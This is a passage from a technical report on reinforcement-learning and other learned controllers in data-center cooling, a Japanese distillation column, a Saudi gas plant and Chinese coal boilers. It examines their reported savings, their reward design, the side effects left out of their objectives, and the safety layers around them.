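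Evaporation saves electricity because it can reach a lower temperature. A dry cooler cannot cool water below the outdoor air temperature, but a cooling tower can approach the wet-bulb temperature. This is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, and it is lower than the air temperature unless the air is saturated. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, treats this as the basic difference between the two methods. On a hot day, a dry system has to run its fans faster or start its compressors.

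Companies often describe newer data centers as "closed-loop", meaning that the liquid cooling the chips circulates in sealed pipes. The heat still has to leave the building, and the cooling system may evaporate water to remove it. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* cites a closed-loop data center that needs up to 8 million gallons of water a day (about 30,000 cubic meters) in the hottest weather.

### Power and water usage effectiveness

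Operators usually measure cooling efficiency with two ratios:

$$\text{PUE}=\frac{\text{total electricity used by the site}}{\text{electricity used by the computing equipment}},\qquad \text{WUE}=\frac{\text{water used on site (liters)}}{\text{electricity used by the computing equipment (kWh)}}.$$

Lower values are better for both power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE). Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives the company's average PUE in 2025 as 1.09, so cooling and other overheads used 0.09 kWh for every kWh of computing.

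PUE doesn't measure water use, so a site that replaces dry cooling with evaporation can improve its PUE however much water it uses. *Water Usage in Data Centers*, a report from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, gives the example of a 150 MW data center. With water-cooled chillers and a WUE of 2.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, it uses about 970 million gallons a year. With liquid-cooled servers and dry coolers, at a WUE of 0.2, it uses 69 million.

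WUE leaves out the water that power stations use, and it treats a liter in a desert like a liter in a wet region. Masanet (2026) notes in *Estimating data center water use* that some analysts count all the water a site takes in, while others count only what it consumes. This makes comparisons between companies uncertain, including Amazon's statement that its 2025 WUE was 0.12 against Google's 1.15 (TechRadar, *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*).

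A data center's PUE can also improve while its electricity use rises. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities. Warmer cooling water reduces the cooling plant's work, but it makes the chips hotter, and hotter chips draw more power. That extra power increases the denominator of PUE, which improves the ratio. With evaporative cooling in San Francisco, total electricity use was lowest with water at 21°C, but the cooling system's efficiency ratio kept improving at higher temperatures. A program that minimized PUE there would warm the water too far and waste electricity.

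### What a better-run chiller does to water use

Suppose a chiller plant removes 3,517 kW of heat from a building (1,000 tons of cooling) and its compressors draw about 600 kW. The compressors' electricity also ends up as heat, so the towers have to reject 4,117 kW. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.43 MJ. If all the heat leaves by evaporation, the towers lose

$$\frac{4.117\ \text{MJ/s}}{2.43\ \text{MJ/kg}}\times 3{,}600\ \text{s/h}\approx 6{,}100\ \text{kg/h},$$

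or about 6.1 cubic meters an hour. If a controller cuts the compressors' work by 10%, the towers have 60 kW less to reject and evaporate about 90 liters an hour less, a drop of 1.5%. Electricity and water fall together. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation, where warmer cooling water generally lowered water use until the compressors no longer had to run.

Real towers also remove some heat by warming the air, and that share varies with the weather and the water temperature. The learned controller in the Trane trials often set a lower temperature for the water leaving the towers, which could change the share enough to hide a 1.5% change. Finding out what happened at a particular plant would require a water meter. But about 85% of the heat in the example comes from the building, and running the chillers more efficiently doesn't reduce that part.

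### When the program can choose water

The risk arises when a designer or an optimizer can choose between wet and dry cooling. Many plants can do both. One setting, the outdoor temperature at which the water spray starts, then has a very large effect. Zhang and colleagues varied it in their simulation:

| Outdoor temperature at which spraying starts | Median WUE (L/kWh) |
|---|---|
| 1°C | 1.214 |
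| 10°C | 0.820 |
| 20°C | 0.369 |
| 30°C | 0.026 |
| 40°C | 0.000 |

An optimizer that controlled this setting and minimized only electricity use would spray whenever spraying saved more power than the pumps used. It would not spray all the time, because dry cooling uses little electricity in mild weather, when the fans can turn slowly, while the simulated spray pumps draw constant power. Dry cooling had the lower PUE in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature that Zhang and colleagues examined.

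Such a program would therefore use most of its water in hot weather. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) puts the saving in peak summer cooling power at 25 to 35%, but notes that this concentrates water use on the days when local supplies are under most strain. It also cites a 24-month trial at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory in which a hybrid cooler cut WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 without worsening energy performance. So a plant that can cool without evaporating water may save a lot of water while using little extra electricity, if its operators set it to do so.

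Cooling with water can use a lot of it for each unit of electricity saved. *AI's no-win choice* (Wittenberg and Skibell, 2026) reports Google's calculation that using 264 million gallons of cooling water in central Europe saves 41,000 MWh, or about 24 liters per kWh. If electricity costs 10 cents per kWh, a program that minimizes the combined cost of electricity and water would keep evaporating water until the price of water passed about $4.10 per cubic meter.

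Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026), in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*, propose putting water into the objective:

$$\min\sum_t\Big[\lambda_t^{w}w_t+\lambda_t^{b}\,|p_t^{b}|+\lambda_t^{p}\,C_t\Big].$$

Here $w_t$ is the water used in period $t$, $p_t^{b}$ is the power going into or out of the batteries, and $C_t$ is the penalty for slowing down the computers. The weights $\lambda$ can change over time. In a drought, the operator could raise $\lambda_t^{w}$ until the program almost stopped spraying water. The site's total power has a hard limit. Ren and colleagues tested the trade-off between water and batteries only in an idealized simulation of a data center in Austin, Texas.

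Measures of water use may also need to account for local scarcity. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues, 2026) simulated programs that move computing jobs between data centers. When the program minimized liters, it often saved some water but sent work to places where water was scarcer, either at the data center or at the power stations supplying it, so water use weighted by local scarcity went up. A program that counted both scarcity and carbon emissions cut the weighted figure by up to 25%.

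### Water at the power station

Dry cooling needs more electricity, and many power stations evaporate water to generate it. Talukder and colleagues give a US average of 1.8 liters per kWh, excluding hydroelectric dams. Google's calculation implies that evaporative cooling uses far more water, 24 liters for each kWh it saves. However, that figure is for cooling in central Europe, while the 1.8 liters is for American power stations.

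Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, made this comparison for a modeled data center in Michigan with 200 MW of computing equipment. They simulated which power stations would supply it hour by hour.

| Cooling | Electricity (TWh a year) | Water on site (million m³) | Water at power stations (million m³) | Total water (million m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
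| Water-cooled chiller | 3.08 | 6.45 | 4.48 | 10.93 |
| Outside air, with water-cooled chiller as needed | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 7.19 |
| Air-cooled chiller | 4.06 | 0.21 | 5.91 | 6.12 |

Switching from the water-cooled to the air-cooled chiller raised both electricity use and water use at power stations by 32%, but total water use fell by 44%. The mixed system used the least electricity. This result probably overstates its advantage, because Alston and colleagues assumed the best efficiency in the published range for the mixed system whenever it ran on outside air, and the worst for the other two systems.

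Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts US data centers' direct water consumption at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, and cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons for the electricity they used in 2023. Hager (2026), in *Experts say powering data centers uses more water than cooling them*, makes the same comparison. These national totals can mislead when choosing a cooling method, because most of the electricity runs the computers, which need it however the building is cooled. Only the extra electricity for dry cooling is relevant. The totals also depend on how analysts treat evaporation from reservoirs behind dams. Masanet shows that two accounting methods give 84 and 4.32 liters per kWh for US hydropower.

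The water used for cooling and the water used to generate electricity also come from different places. In a second scenario with three large data centers, Alston and colleagues found that one Michigan river basin with no data center nearby would lose a further 1.5% of its available water each year, all of it to power generation. A data center's own water report would not include that loss.

### Google's policy and local objections

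Roughly two-thirds of Google's data centers use evaporative cooling, according to Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash*. The others use air cooling or unconventional sources such as recycled water. Bikash Koley, a Google vice president, told Axios that air cooling uses about 10% more energy on average and roughly twice that on a hot day. Google argues that evaporation is the better environmental choice where water is plentiful because it reduces demand on the grid. The company says it assesses the local watershed before building a data center, considers water cooling only if supplies are healthy, and chooses air cooling or recycled water if the source is at high risk.

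The trade-off between electricity and water is known, and people settle it when they design a data center. Wittenberg and Skibell report that Google's data center in Las Vegas used 359.9 million gallons for cooling in 2024, while one near Reno has no evaporative cooling and needs more power. Google acknowledges that preferring water in some regions will increase its water footprint. Its water consumption rose 34% in 2025 to 10.9 billion gallons, mostly because of data centers, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). The company was expanding quickly, so that rise is not evidence about its cooling controller.

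Microsoft and the developer QTS have promised cooling that uses no water, and accept that it will use more electricity. Amazon plans to cool a site in Louisiana with outside air for 87% of the year and by evaporating water for the rest.

Many residents don't want to leave the choice to the companies. Quartz (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which more than 70% of Americans opposed data-center construction nearby, and one in five mentioned water. Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale in Arizona have capped industrial water use. The city council of Aurora, Colorado, went further in September 2026 and banned evaporative cooling at future data centers, as Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026) reports. A ban is easy to check, and no optimizer can relax it to save electricity. But it also rules out evaporation on the few hot afternoons when a little water would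 relieve the grid most.

A draft European rating scheme takes a milder approach. It includes both PUE and WUE among its main indicators, according to Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's *CNDCP Recommendations on the Draft Delegated Act* (2026), an industry group's response. If an operator used more water to improve its PUE, the extra water use would then show up in its WUE.

### Meta's airflow controller

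Meta reported that a learned controller reduced both electricity and water use. Most of its older data centers cool their servers with outdoor air, which passes through filters and a misting chamber before fans push it into the server rooms. The mist cools the air when it is too hot and moistens it when it is too dry. Meta keeps the air within fixed limits of 65 to 85°F (18 to 30°C) and 13 to 80% relative humidity.

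Meta's controller adjusts only the airflow setpoint. The company trained it by reinforcement learning in a physics-based simulator, starting from past readings, so that it would not have to experiment on a working site. In 2021 it began controlling airflow directly at one of Meta's data-center regions. Over the next couple of years, fan energy fell by 20% on average and water use by 4%.

Electricity and water use both fell because the old rules had supplied more air than the servers needed. With less air to move, the fans used less electricity, and in hot or dry weather there was also less air to mist. Under the cube rule, fan power varies with the cube of airflow, so a 20% energy saving corresponds to only about 7% less air. The water saving is smaller still, which is plausible because the airflow reduction varied with temperature and the misting runs only in some weather. The program could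 not replace fan power with extra mist because other control loops handled temperature and humidity.

Meta describes the reward as energy or water efficiency but gives no formula, so it is unclear whether the program was rewarded for saving water. Meta measured the savings in operation, but it also built the controller and did not explain how it made the comparison. It has since extended the approach to its other air-cooled data centers, but its 2026 account repeats the pilot's percentages and gives no results for those sites.

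None of the published accounts of the Google, Trane and Meta controllers gives the volume of water a site used before and after installation. Meta's 4% figure for water use comes closest. Google publishes annual water use by location, but an outsider would need to know when a controller began operating at each site and how much the computing load changed that year to find its effect in those totals.

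## A distillation column run by reinforcement learning

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has let a reinforcement-learning program from the automation company Yokogawa set two valves on one of its distillation columns since early 2022. Owners of chemical plants have more reason to avoid learned controllers than owners of data centers do, because a bad setting in a data center can overheat the servers, while chemical plants hold flammable liquids and gases under pressure. No published account reports a harmful side effect, but nearly all of the accounts come from the two companies.

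### The column and its two valves

Distillation separates liquids by boiling point. A heat exchanger called a reboiler boils part of the liquid at the bottom of a tall column. The vapor rises and meets liquid flowing down, and where they touch, the substance that boils at a lower temperature tends to move into the vapor. That substance collects at the top and the others at the bottom. If the boiling points are close together, the separation takes many such exchanges and a steady supply of heat.

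The column in Yokkaichi separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Its reboiler uses waste heat as well as steam. Boiling removes liquid from the bottom of the column, so the heat supply affects the liquid level. Swings in the level can spoil the product. Extra steam can help control the level, but producing it uses fuel and costs money.

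The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold its rubber business to ENEOS. A month earlier, JSR had described the column to a committee of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), as recorded in the minutes, *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回）議事録* (2022). The waste heat fluctuated so much that PID loops had failed. Advanced process control, the industry's name for model-based methods such as model-predictive control, had also failed, because engineers couldn't model the disturbances. Rain and snow added sudden temperature changes. Operators therefore adjusted the two reboiler valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

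The learned controller sets the same two valves. Its inputs include the amount of feed, temperatures and the amount of product, according to FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster management agency. Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say that the controller keeps the level within 5% of the target, and that they would like to narrow this to about 2%.

In the announcement by Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology who helped develop the algorithm, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. The companies say they wanted a steady level, good product and as much use of waste heat as possible. They have not published the reward formula, so outsiders can't tell which other quantities, if any, it included.

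### An algorithm that learns in small steps

The algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa and the Nara institute developed it in 2018 from a method for training robots. Each part of the name refers to a way of learning from fewer trials.

Dynamic policy programming limits how far the policy moves at each update. Early in training, the estimated value of an action rests on very little data and is often wrong. A program that switched at once to the highest estimate could jump from one bad policy to another. Dynamic policy programming instead subtracts a cost for departing from the previous policy. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022) gives the rule, which in slightly shorter notation is

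$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\bar\pi(a|s)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the new policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar\pi$ is the previous policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated reward from the action, including rewards likely to follow later. The logarithm, averaged over the actions, measures how much the two policies differ, and a smaller $\eta$ penalizes this difference more heavily. The best new policy is proportional to $\bar\pi(a|s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$.

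Suppose a program has been choosing equally between two valve movements, and it now estimates the value of one as 1 higher than the other. With $\eta=0.5$, the new policy picks the higher-valued movement 62% of the time, since $e^{0.5}/(1+e^{0.5})\approx0.62$. If a noisy reading caused the difference, the next trial can correct it before the policy has changed much. If the difference lasts for five updates, the probability reaches 92%. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) shows that such updates gradually move the policy toward the optimal one.

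A kernel is a function that measures how similar two situations are. The program uses it to estimate the value of a new situation from similar ones in its data, so each trial provides information about many combinations of readings.

The number of possible actions multiplies with each added valve, as it did with the settings of the chiller plants. The "factorial" in FKDPP refers to splitting each action into parts, so that the program doesn't have to learn about every combination separately. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tested a close relative of FKDPP on a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant. The method learned a stable policy without a model of the process.

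The clearest published test on real equipment used a simpler version, without the factorial part. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used three water tanks, each draining into the one below. The program had to hold the bottom tank 30% full by adjusting the flow into the top one. Every two seconds it changed the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points, and received the reward

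$$R=0.1\,\big(30-|L-30|\big),$$

where $L$ is the level in the bottom tank, in percent. Each trial had 200 steps, and training took 30 trials, or 6,000 valve decisions, over about four hours. The team ran the experiment with two sets of inputs.

| Controller | Time to settle near the target | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 s | 29.96% |
| Learned, one set of readings per step | Did not settle | 26.56% (± 11.95) |
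| Learned, four sets of readings per step | 82 s | 31.36% (± 1.49) |

With the richer inputs, the learned controller settled in less than half the time PID took, though PID held the level closer to 30% afterwards. The learned controller failed when it had only one set of readings per step, so the inputs mattered as well as the number of trials. The team tuned the PID loop by a standard textbook method that often overshoots, as it did here, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

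Yokogawa's marketing relies heavily on the figure of 30 trials. The figure appears in *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Purdum, 2025), an interview with the Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan for a trade magazine's award series. Training for the butadiene column was more extensive. JSR told the ministry that the simulator fit a month of learning into a day, and that the team repeated this several times and kept the model that did best against past data. According to *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, much of the work of setting up such algorithms is tuning them by trial and error. Gopalakrishnan says a typical deployment takes one to two years.

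### From simulator to routine use

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from the ministry. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, checked it against past records and used it to train the controller. They then installed the controller on site and examined how it responded to live readings and two years of old data.

For the next three months, operators entered its recommended valve settings by hand. (An ENEOS Materials manager later said this stage lasted six months.) JSR reported that product quality varied and that the level at the bottom of the column swung too much. These faults had not appeared in simulation, which had also missed problems in Darmstadt. The team revised the model and chose the version with the smallest swings, although it ran somewhat higher than the operators did.

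Direct control began on January 17, 2022. For 35 days, nobody adjusted the two valves by hand, and all of the product met its specification. JSR told the ministry that the process again tended to run high, but not by enough to affect quality. The minutes don't specify which reading was high. This is the closest thing to an unwanted effect in the public accounts, but if the reading was the level or the product quality, the controller was failing to fully control something it was supposed to manage, which isn't a side effect.

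During those 35 days, operators phoned a member of staff several times to ask whether they could stop the program, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They let it continue. So the lack of takeovers reflects the staff's willingness to wait as well as the controller's performance.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa's announcement lists the ability to keep using the same model after plant modifications as a benefit. But according to the company's case study, a more stable version took over in April 2022, after the shutdown. The two accounts may use "model" in different senses. The discrepancy matters because JSR had told the ministry that it still needed to find out how equipment changes would affect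 the controller.

The controller was still in routine use in 2026. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's user conference that it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model.

Sakura also called the 35-day test the first reported case of AI directly controlling outputs in a chemical plant. That may not be right, because according to the same ministry minutes, the parent company, ENEOS Corporation, had already run a butadiene extraction unit for two days with a different learned system, which adjusted about 12 variables without anyone moving a valve. Yokogawa later made the narrower claim that this was the first reinforcement-learning system formally adopted for direct control of a plant, based on a market-research firm's search of public sources in March 2023.

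### The 40% saving

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials report that the controller cut steam use and CO₂ emissions by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote to the 2023 announcement limits the comparison to steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Yokogawa's case study and Control Global's article give the 40% figure without this limit.

A 40% cut in the steam used to control the level could be a much smaller cut in the column's total steam. Suppose a column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 3 of them to control the level. Cutting those 3 tonnes by 40% would save 1.2 tonnes, or 12% of the column's steam. The companies have not published the real quantities, so the saving for the whole column is unknown. The footnote defines the CO₂ figure as the emissions that correspond to the steam, so it isn't a separate finding.

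Manual control may also have been an easy baseline to beat. Plant staff say a person can't operate both valves at once, so operators may have used extra steam as a safety margin between adjustments. Earlier attempts with PID and advanced process control had failed, but the companies haven't published a comparison with a newly designed model-predictive controller. Some of the 40% may therefore come from automating the valves rather than from reinforcement learning in particular.

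The saving counts as measured in operation under this report's labels. Gopalakrishnan says that the customer, ENEOS Materials, calculated and approved the figure. This makes it somewhat more credible, since ENEOS Materials pays for the steam and would gain little from an inflated figure. But the two companies haven't given the baseline dates or the production rates in the two periods, so outsiders can't compare the periods under similar conditions, as the Trane trials did.

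Using more waste heat can also shift a burden elsewhere, as in the conference-room example. If another part of the plant could have used the same heat, it may now need more steam, and the column's 40% would overstate the plant's saving. If the plant would otherwise have discarded the heat, the saving is real, and the cooling system also has less heat to remove. The companies have published no steam figures for the whole site, so both possibilities are inferred from how the process works.

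### How a plant contains a bad action

Process engineers assume that any controller will sometimes fail, so they surround it with layers of protection, each of which should be able to prevent an accident if the earlier layers don't work. One layer is the safety-instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and shutoff valves. If the pressure in a column rises too far, for example, this system cuts off the heat whatever the ordinary controls are doing. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for designing and maintaining such systems in the process industries, they should be independent of ordinary control. An optimizer should be able to send commands to the ordinary control system but should not be able to change the safety system's limits or switch it off.

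Suppose a controller pushes the pressure dangerously high once every ten years, operators miss one alarm in ten, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, accidents happen $0.1\times0.1\times0.01=0.0001$ times a year, or once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm and the safety system use the same pressure sensor as the controller, one faulty sensor can make all three fail, so these rates can't simply be multiplied.

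Separate limits are especially important for a learned controller. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major remaining challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. Gopalakrishnan describes a coded penalty that grows as the process moves away from the desired outcome, but this is not a hard limit.

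The accounts of the Yokkaichi column mention most of the usual layers.

| Layer | What it does | Reported at Yokkaichi? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | Keep valve settings within a fixed range | Yes |
| Alarms | Warn operators of abnormal readings | Yes |
| Operator takeover | Stops the program and restores ordinary control | Yes |
| Interlocks | Block an action or stop equipment when a reading crosses a limit | Yes |
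| Safety-instrumented system | Forces the process into a safe state, using separate equipment | "Safety instrumentation", with no standard or rating named |
| Relief valves and containment | Release excess pressure and hold spills | Not mentioned |

Sakura said that the AI model was "never the only safety barrier." The agency's description of the column, part of a March 2021 collection by three ministries, supports this. In that description, the program's output is limited to the safe operating range, and the interlocks and alarms are independent of the learned system. But operators of the version described there judged every recommendation before acting on it, and direct control later removed that check.

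ENEOS Corporation disclosed more about the limits of its own system. When it applied the government's reliability guideline, it found that its program covered only steady operation, so staff needed a clear warning that it did not cover start-up and shutdown. It also found the program's predictions would be less accurate where training data were scarce, and began developing a way to flag such cases. Neither ENEOS Materials nor Yokogawa has said publicly whether the Yokkaichi controller runs during start-up.

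The fallback at Yokkaichi also depends on people. Operators ordinarily used to control this column by adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, and those who rarely do this may get worse at it. METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook on automation in plant safety, reports a similar worry from Kansai Electric that automating routine work at its power stations could erode the skills staff rely on in an accident. Any such loss at Yokkaichi is inferred, and maintenance periods may give operators some practice.

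All these layers protect against dangerous conditions. The government's guideline explains how to combine an AI assessment with conventional hazard studies, according to FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*. In a HAZOP, one common type of hazard study, a team asks what would happen if each flow, temperature or level in the plant were higher or lower than intended. A valve that wears out two years early, or a boiler elsewhere on the site that burns more fuel, may never create a hazard, so no alarm or interlock would respond. As with the limits on the chiller plants, someone has to think of an effect before the plant's systems can monitor it.

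### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa has since installed the same algorithm at a much larger site. In October 2025, it announced that several FKDPP controllers were running at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). They control the removal of acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. In the usual process, a solution of chemicals called amines absorbs these gases in one column. Steam then heats the solution in another column to drive off the gases, so that the plant can reuse the solution.

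Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would still apply. The company reports that the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. The announcement gives no baseline for these comparisons. Yokogawa calls the results initial and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. Khalid Y. Al Qahtani, a senior vice president at Aramco, praised the project in the announcement but gave no figures. The deployment is well confirmed, but Yokogawa is the only source for the size of the savings.

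If the controllers save amine and steam by circulating less solution, they also leave less spare capacity to absorb hydrogen sulfide, which is toxic and corrodes pipes. A sensible reward or limit would cover the sulfur left in the gas, and Aramco has strong reasons to check it. But Yokogawa's announcement contains no sulfur measurements, so this risk is inferred from how the process works. Yokogawa describes the controllers as coordinated but doesn't explain how. Without coordination, one controller could save steam in its own section by passing on amine that still contains acid gas.

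Yokogawa calls the controllers "AI agents", and *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* (Payne, 2025) uses the term "agentic AI", which now often refers to language models that carry out tasks. In reinforcement learning, "agent" has long meant any program that chooses actions and learns from rewards. The Fadhili agents turn sensor readings into control actions and do not read or write text. Gopalakrishnan added to the confusion by warning that people must guard such systems against hallucination, a term that usually refers to false statements by language models. Controllers like these can still respond badly to readings unlike those in their training.

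### Four years without a reported problem

Yokogawa sells the algorithm, and the plant's staff won a company award for using it. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage of Sakura's talk. Nobody outside the two companies has published measurements from the column. The 2024 survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* mentions a variant of the algorithm, but only for its use on a vinyl acetate process.

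Comparing the accounts gives some idea of what promotional material leaves out. JSR told the ministry about uneven quality, swings in the level and a tendency to run high. A year later, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced that "no problems were observed" in the field test, without mentioning the swings or the later deviation. The statement may be accurate, since the worst swings came before direct control and JSR considered the later deviation harmless.

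How much the silence shows depends on how likely outsiders would be to hear of a problem. Let $p$ be the probability that some side effect occurred, and $q$ the probability that it would have become public if it had. After years without a report, the probability that it occurred is

$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

With an illustrative $p=30\%$, the silence lowers the probability to about 2% if the effect would almost certainly become public ($q=95\%$), but only to 29% if it would almost never become public ($q=5\%$).

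A fire or a large leak would probably have become public, because Japanese law requires plants to report accidents involving high-pressure gas, and neighbors and journalists would notice a serious one. Four years without such a report are good evidence that the controller hasn't caused a major accident. Worn valves, extra steam use elsewhere on the site and declining operator skills could easily go unreported. The companies may not have measured them, and would have little reason to publish the results if they had.

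Engineers at Yokkaichi could check some of these effects with ordinary plant data. They could count valve movements before and after January 2022 to see whether the learned controller moves the valves more than the operators did, and use steam meters across the site to see whether the column's steam saving increased steam use in other units. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* reports that the test system included data-logging software, so some of the data may already exist.

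## Emissions left out of the objective at coal plants and sewage works

Saving steam at Yokkaichi also cut CO₂ emissions, because making steam burns fuel. But saving energy doesn't always cut emissions, especially when one setting affects several of them at once, as the air supply does in coal boilers and sewage tanks. Less air in a boiler can reduce heat losses and nitrogen oxides but raise carbon monoxide and corrode the boiler's tubes. Less air in a sewage tank saves electricity but can increase emissions of nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas.

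### Air in a coal boiler

A coal-fired unit grinds coal to powder, blows it into a furnace with air and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Operators supply more air than the coal strictly needs, because fuel and air never mix perfectly. They judge the excess from the oxygen left in the flue gas, the exhaust that leaves the furnace. Air is about 21% oxygen, so if the flue gas contains $O$ percent, the excess is roughly

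$$\frac{O}{21-O}.$$

A reading of 3.5% means about 20% more air than complete burning requires, and 2.1% means about 11%.

The extra air carries heat out of the chimney, so reducing it makes the boiler more efficient. With less oxygen in the flame, less of the nitrogen in the coal and air turns into nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and fine particles. But if the air runs short, some carbon leaves as carbon monoxide and some stays unburned in the ash. Oxygen-starved gas near the furnace walls also contains sulfur compounds that corrode the steel tubes carrying the boiler's water.

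| Quantity | Usual effect of less air | When operators can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Heat lost up the chimney | Falls | Within minutes |
| Nitrogen oxides | Fall | Within minutes |
| Carbon monoxide | Rises, steeply once air is short | Within minutes, with a gas analyzer |
| Unburned carbon in ash | Rises | Often hours later, from ash samples |
| Corrosion of wall tubes | Rises where gas near the wall lacks oxygen | Months or years later, at inspections |

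A full calculation of combustion efficiency counts unburned carbon and carbon monoxide as losses, because both are wasted fuel, but it leaves out corrosion, which doesn't affect current efficiency. A controller scored only on efficiency and nitrogen oxides could therefore improve both by cutting air, with no penalty for thinning the tubes.

### The reward in DeepThermal

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind, built at the technology company JD and installed at four Chinese coal plants. Like the controller that Xianyuan Zhan, the first author, later tried in Chinese server rooms, it uses offline reinforcement learning, but it only recommends settings, and operators make the changes. A screen in the control room shows each current setting above the recommended one, in red or yellow if the two are far apart.

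The reward at each step is

$$r_t=0.8\,\text{Effi}_t+0.2\,\text{Emi}_t,$$

where $\text{Effi}_t$ is the combustion efficiency and $\text{Emi}_t$ is the reduction in nitrogen oxides. The team gave efficiency the larger weight because it is the main concern of many power plants. If both terms ran from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.1 in efficiency would outweigh any loss of less than 0.4 in the emissions term. The paper doesn't give the scales, so outsiders can't work out how much extra nitrogen oxide the policy would accept for a given saving in coal.

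Safety limits enter as costs. The policy incurs a cost when the unit misses its required load, or when pressure or temperature goes out of range, and experts chose how heavily to weight each kind of violation. Training looks for the policy with the highest reward whose expected total cost stays below a threshold $l$. It does this with a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on violations:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{predicted cost}-l)\big\}.$$

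The penalty weight rises while the predicted cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below, and $\eta$ sets how fast it changes. Like the daily averages above, a limit on expected total cost allows short violations.

The paper does not mention carbon monoxide or tube corrosion. It presents its list of safety limits as examples, and a plant's own alarms may well cover carbon monoxide. Corrosion is harder to cover because plants usually have no live reading of it on which to set a limit.

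### A simulator built from old records

Each plant supplied one or two years of data from several hundred sensors. The team condensed these into 100 to 170 readings and 30 to 50 actions, at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds, which gave one to two million records. It then trained a neural network to simulate the plant. The network passed information from coal grinding to burning to steam production, following the order of the physical process. The team trained the policy on both this simulator and the real records.

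A policy can learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes, so the team filtered the simulated data twice. It added small random changes to the inputs and threw out predictions that varied too much in response. A second network then estimated how common each remaining situation was in the plant's records. If that estimate $p$ fell below a threshold $l_p$, the software reduced the reward:

$$\hat r\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,(l_p-p)}.$$

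With $\kappa=5$, the value in the team's tests on standard benchmark tasks, a situation 0.2 below the threshold earns half its normal reward.

This preference for familiar situations gives some protection to quantities that the reward leaves out. If operators always kept plenty of air near the walls, the preference steers the policy toward doing the same. But if they sometimes ran with too little, the records of those hours would show good efficiency and low nitrogen oxides, with no data on the tubes, and the policy could learn to run that way more often.

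The simulator's published accuracy figures contain an error. The paper lists a root-mean-square error of 0.00065 and a mean absolute error of 0.00155, but the root-mean-square error can never be smaller than the mean absolute error for the same set of predictions.

### Results after an hour

The team reports tests at two of the four plants. In each test, operators ran the unit at a steady load, began following the recommendations and compared later readings with the initial ones.

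| Plant and load | Largest rise in efficiency (percentage points) | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning, 270 MW | 0.52 | Roughly stable |
| Nanning, 290 MW | 0.31 | Roughly stable |
| Nanning, 310 MW | 0.48 | Roughly stable |
| Langfang, 200 MW | 0.65 | Fell from 128 to 119 mg/m³ |
| Langfang, 250 MW | 0.56 | Roughly stable |
| Langfang, 300 MW | 0.51 | Not stated |

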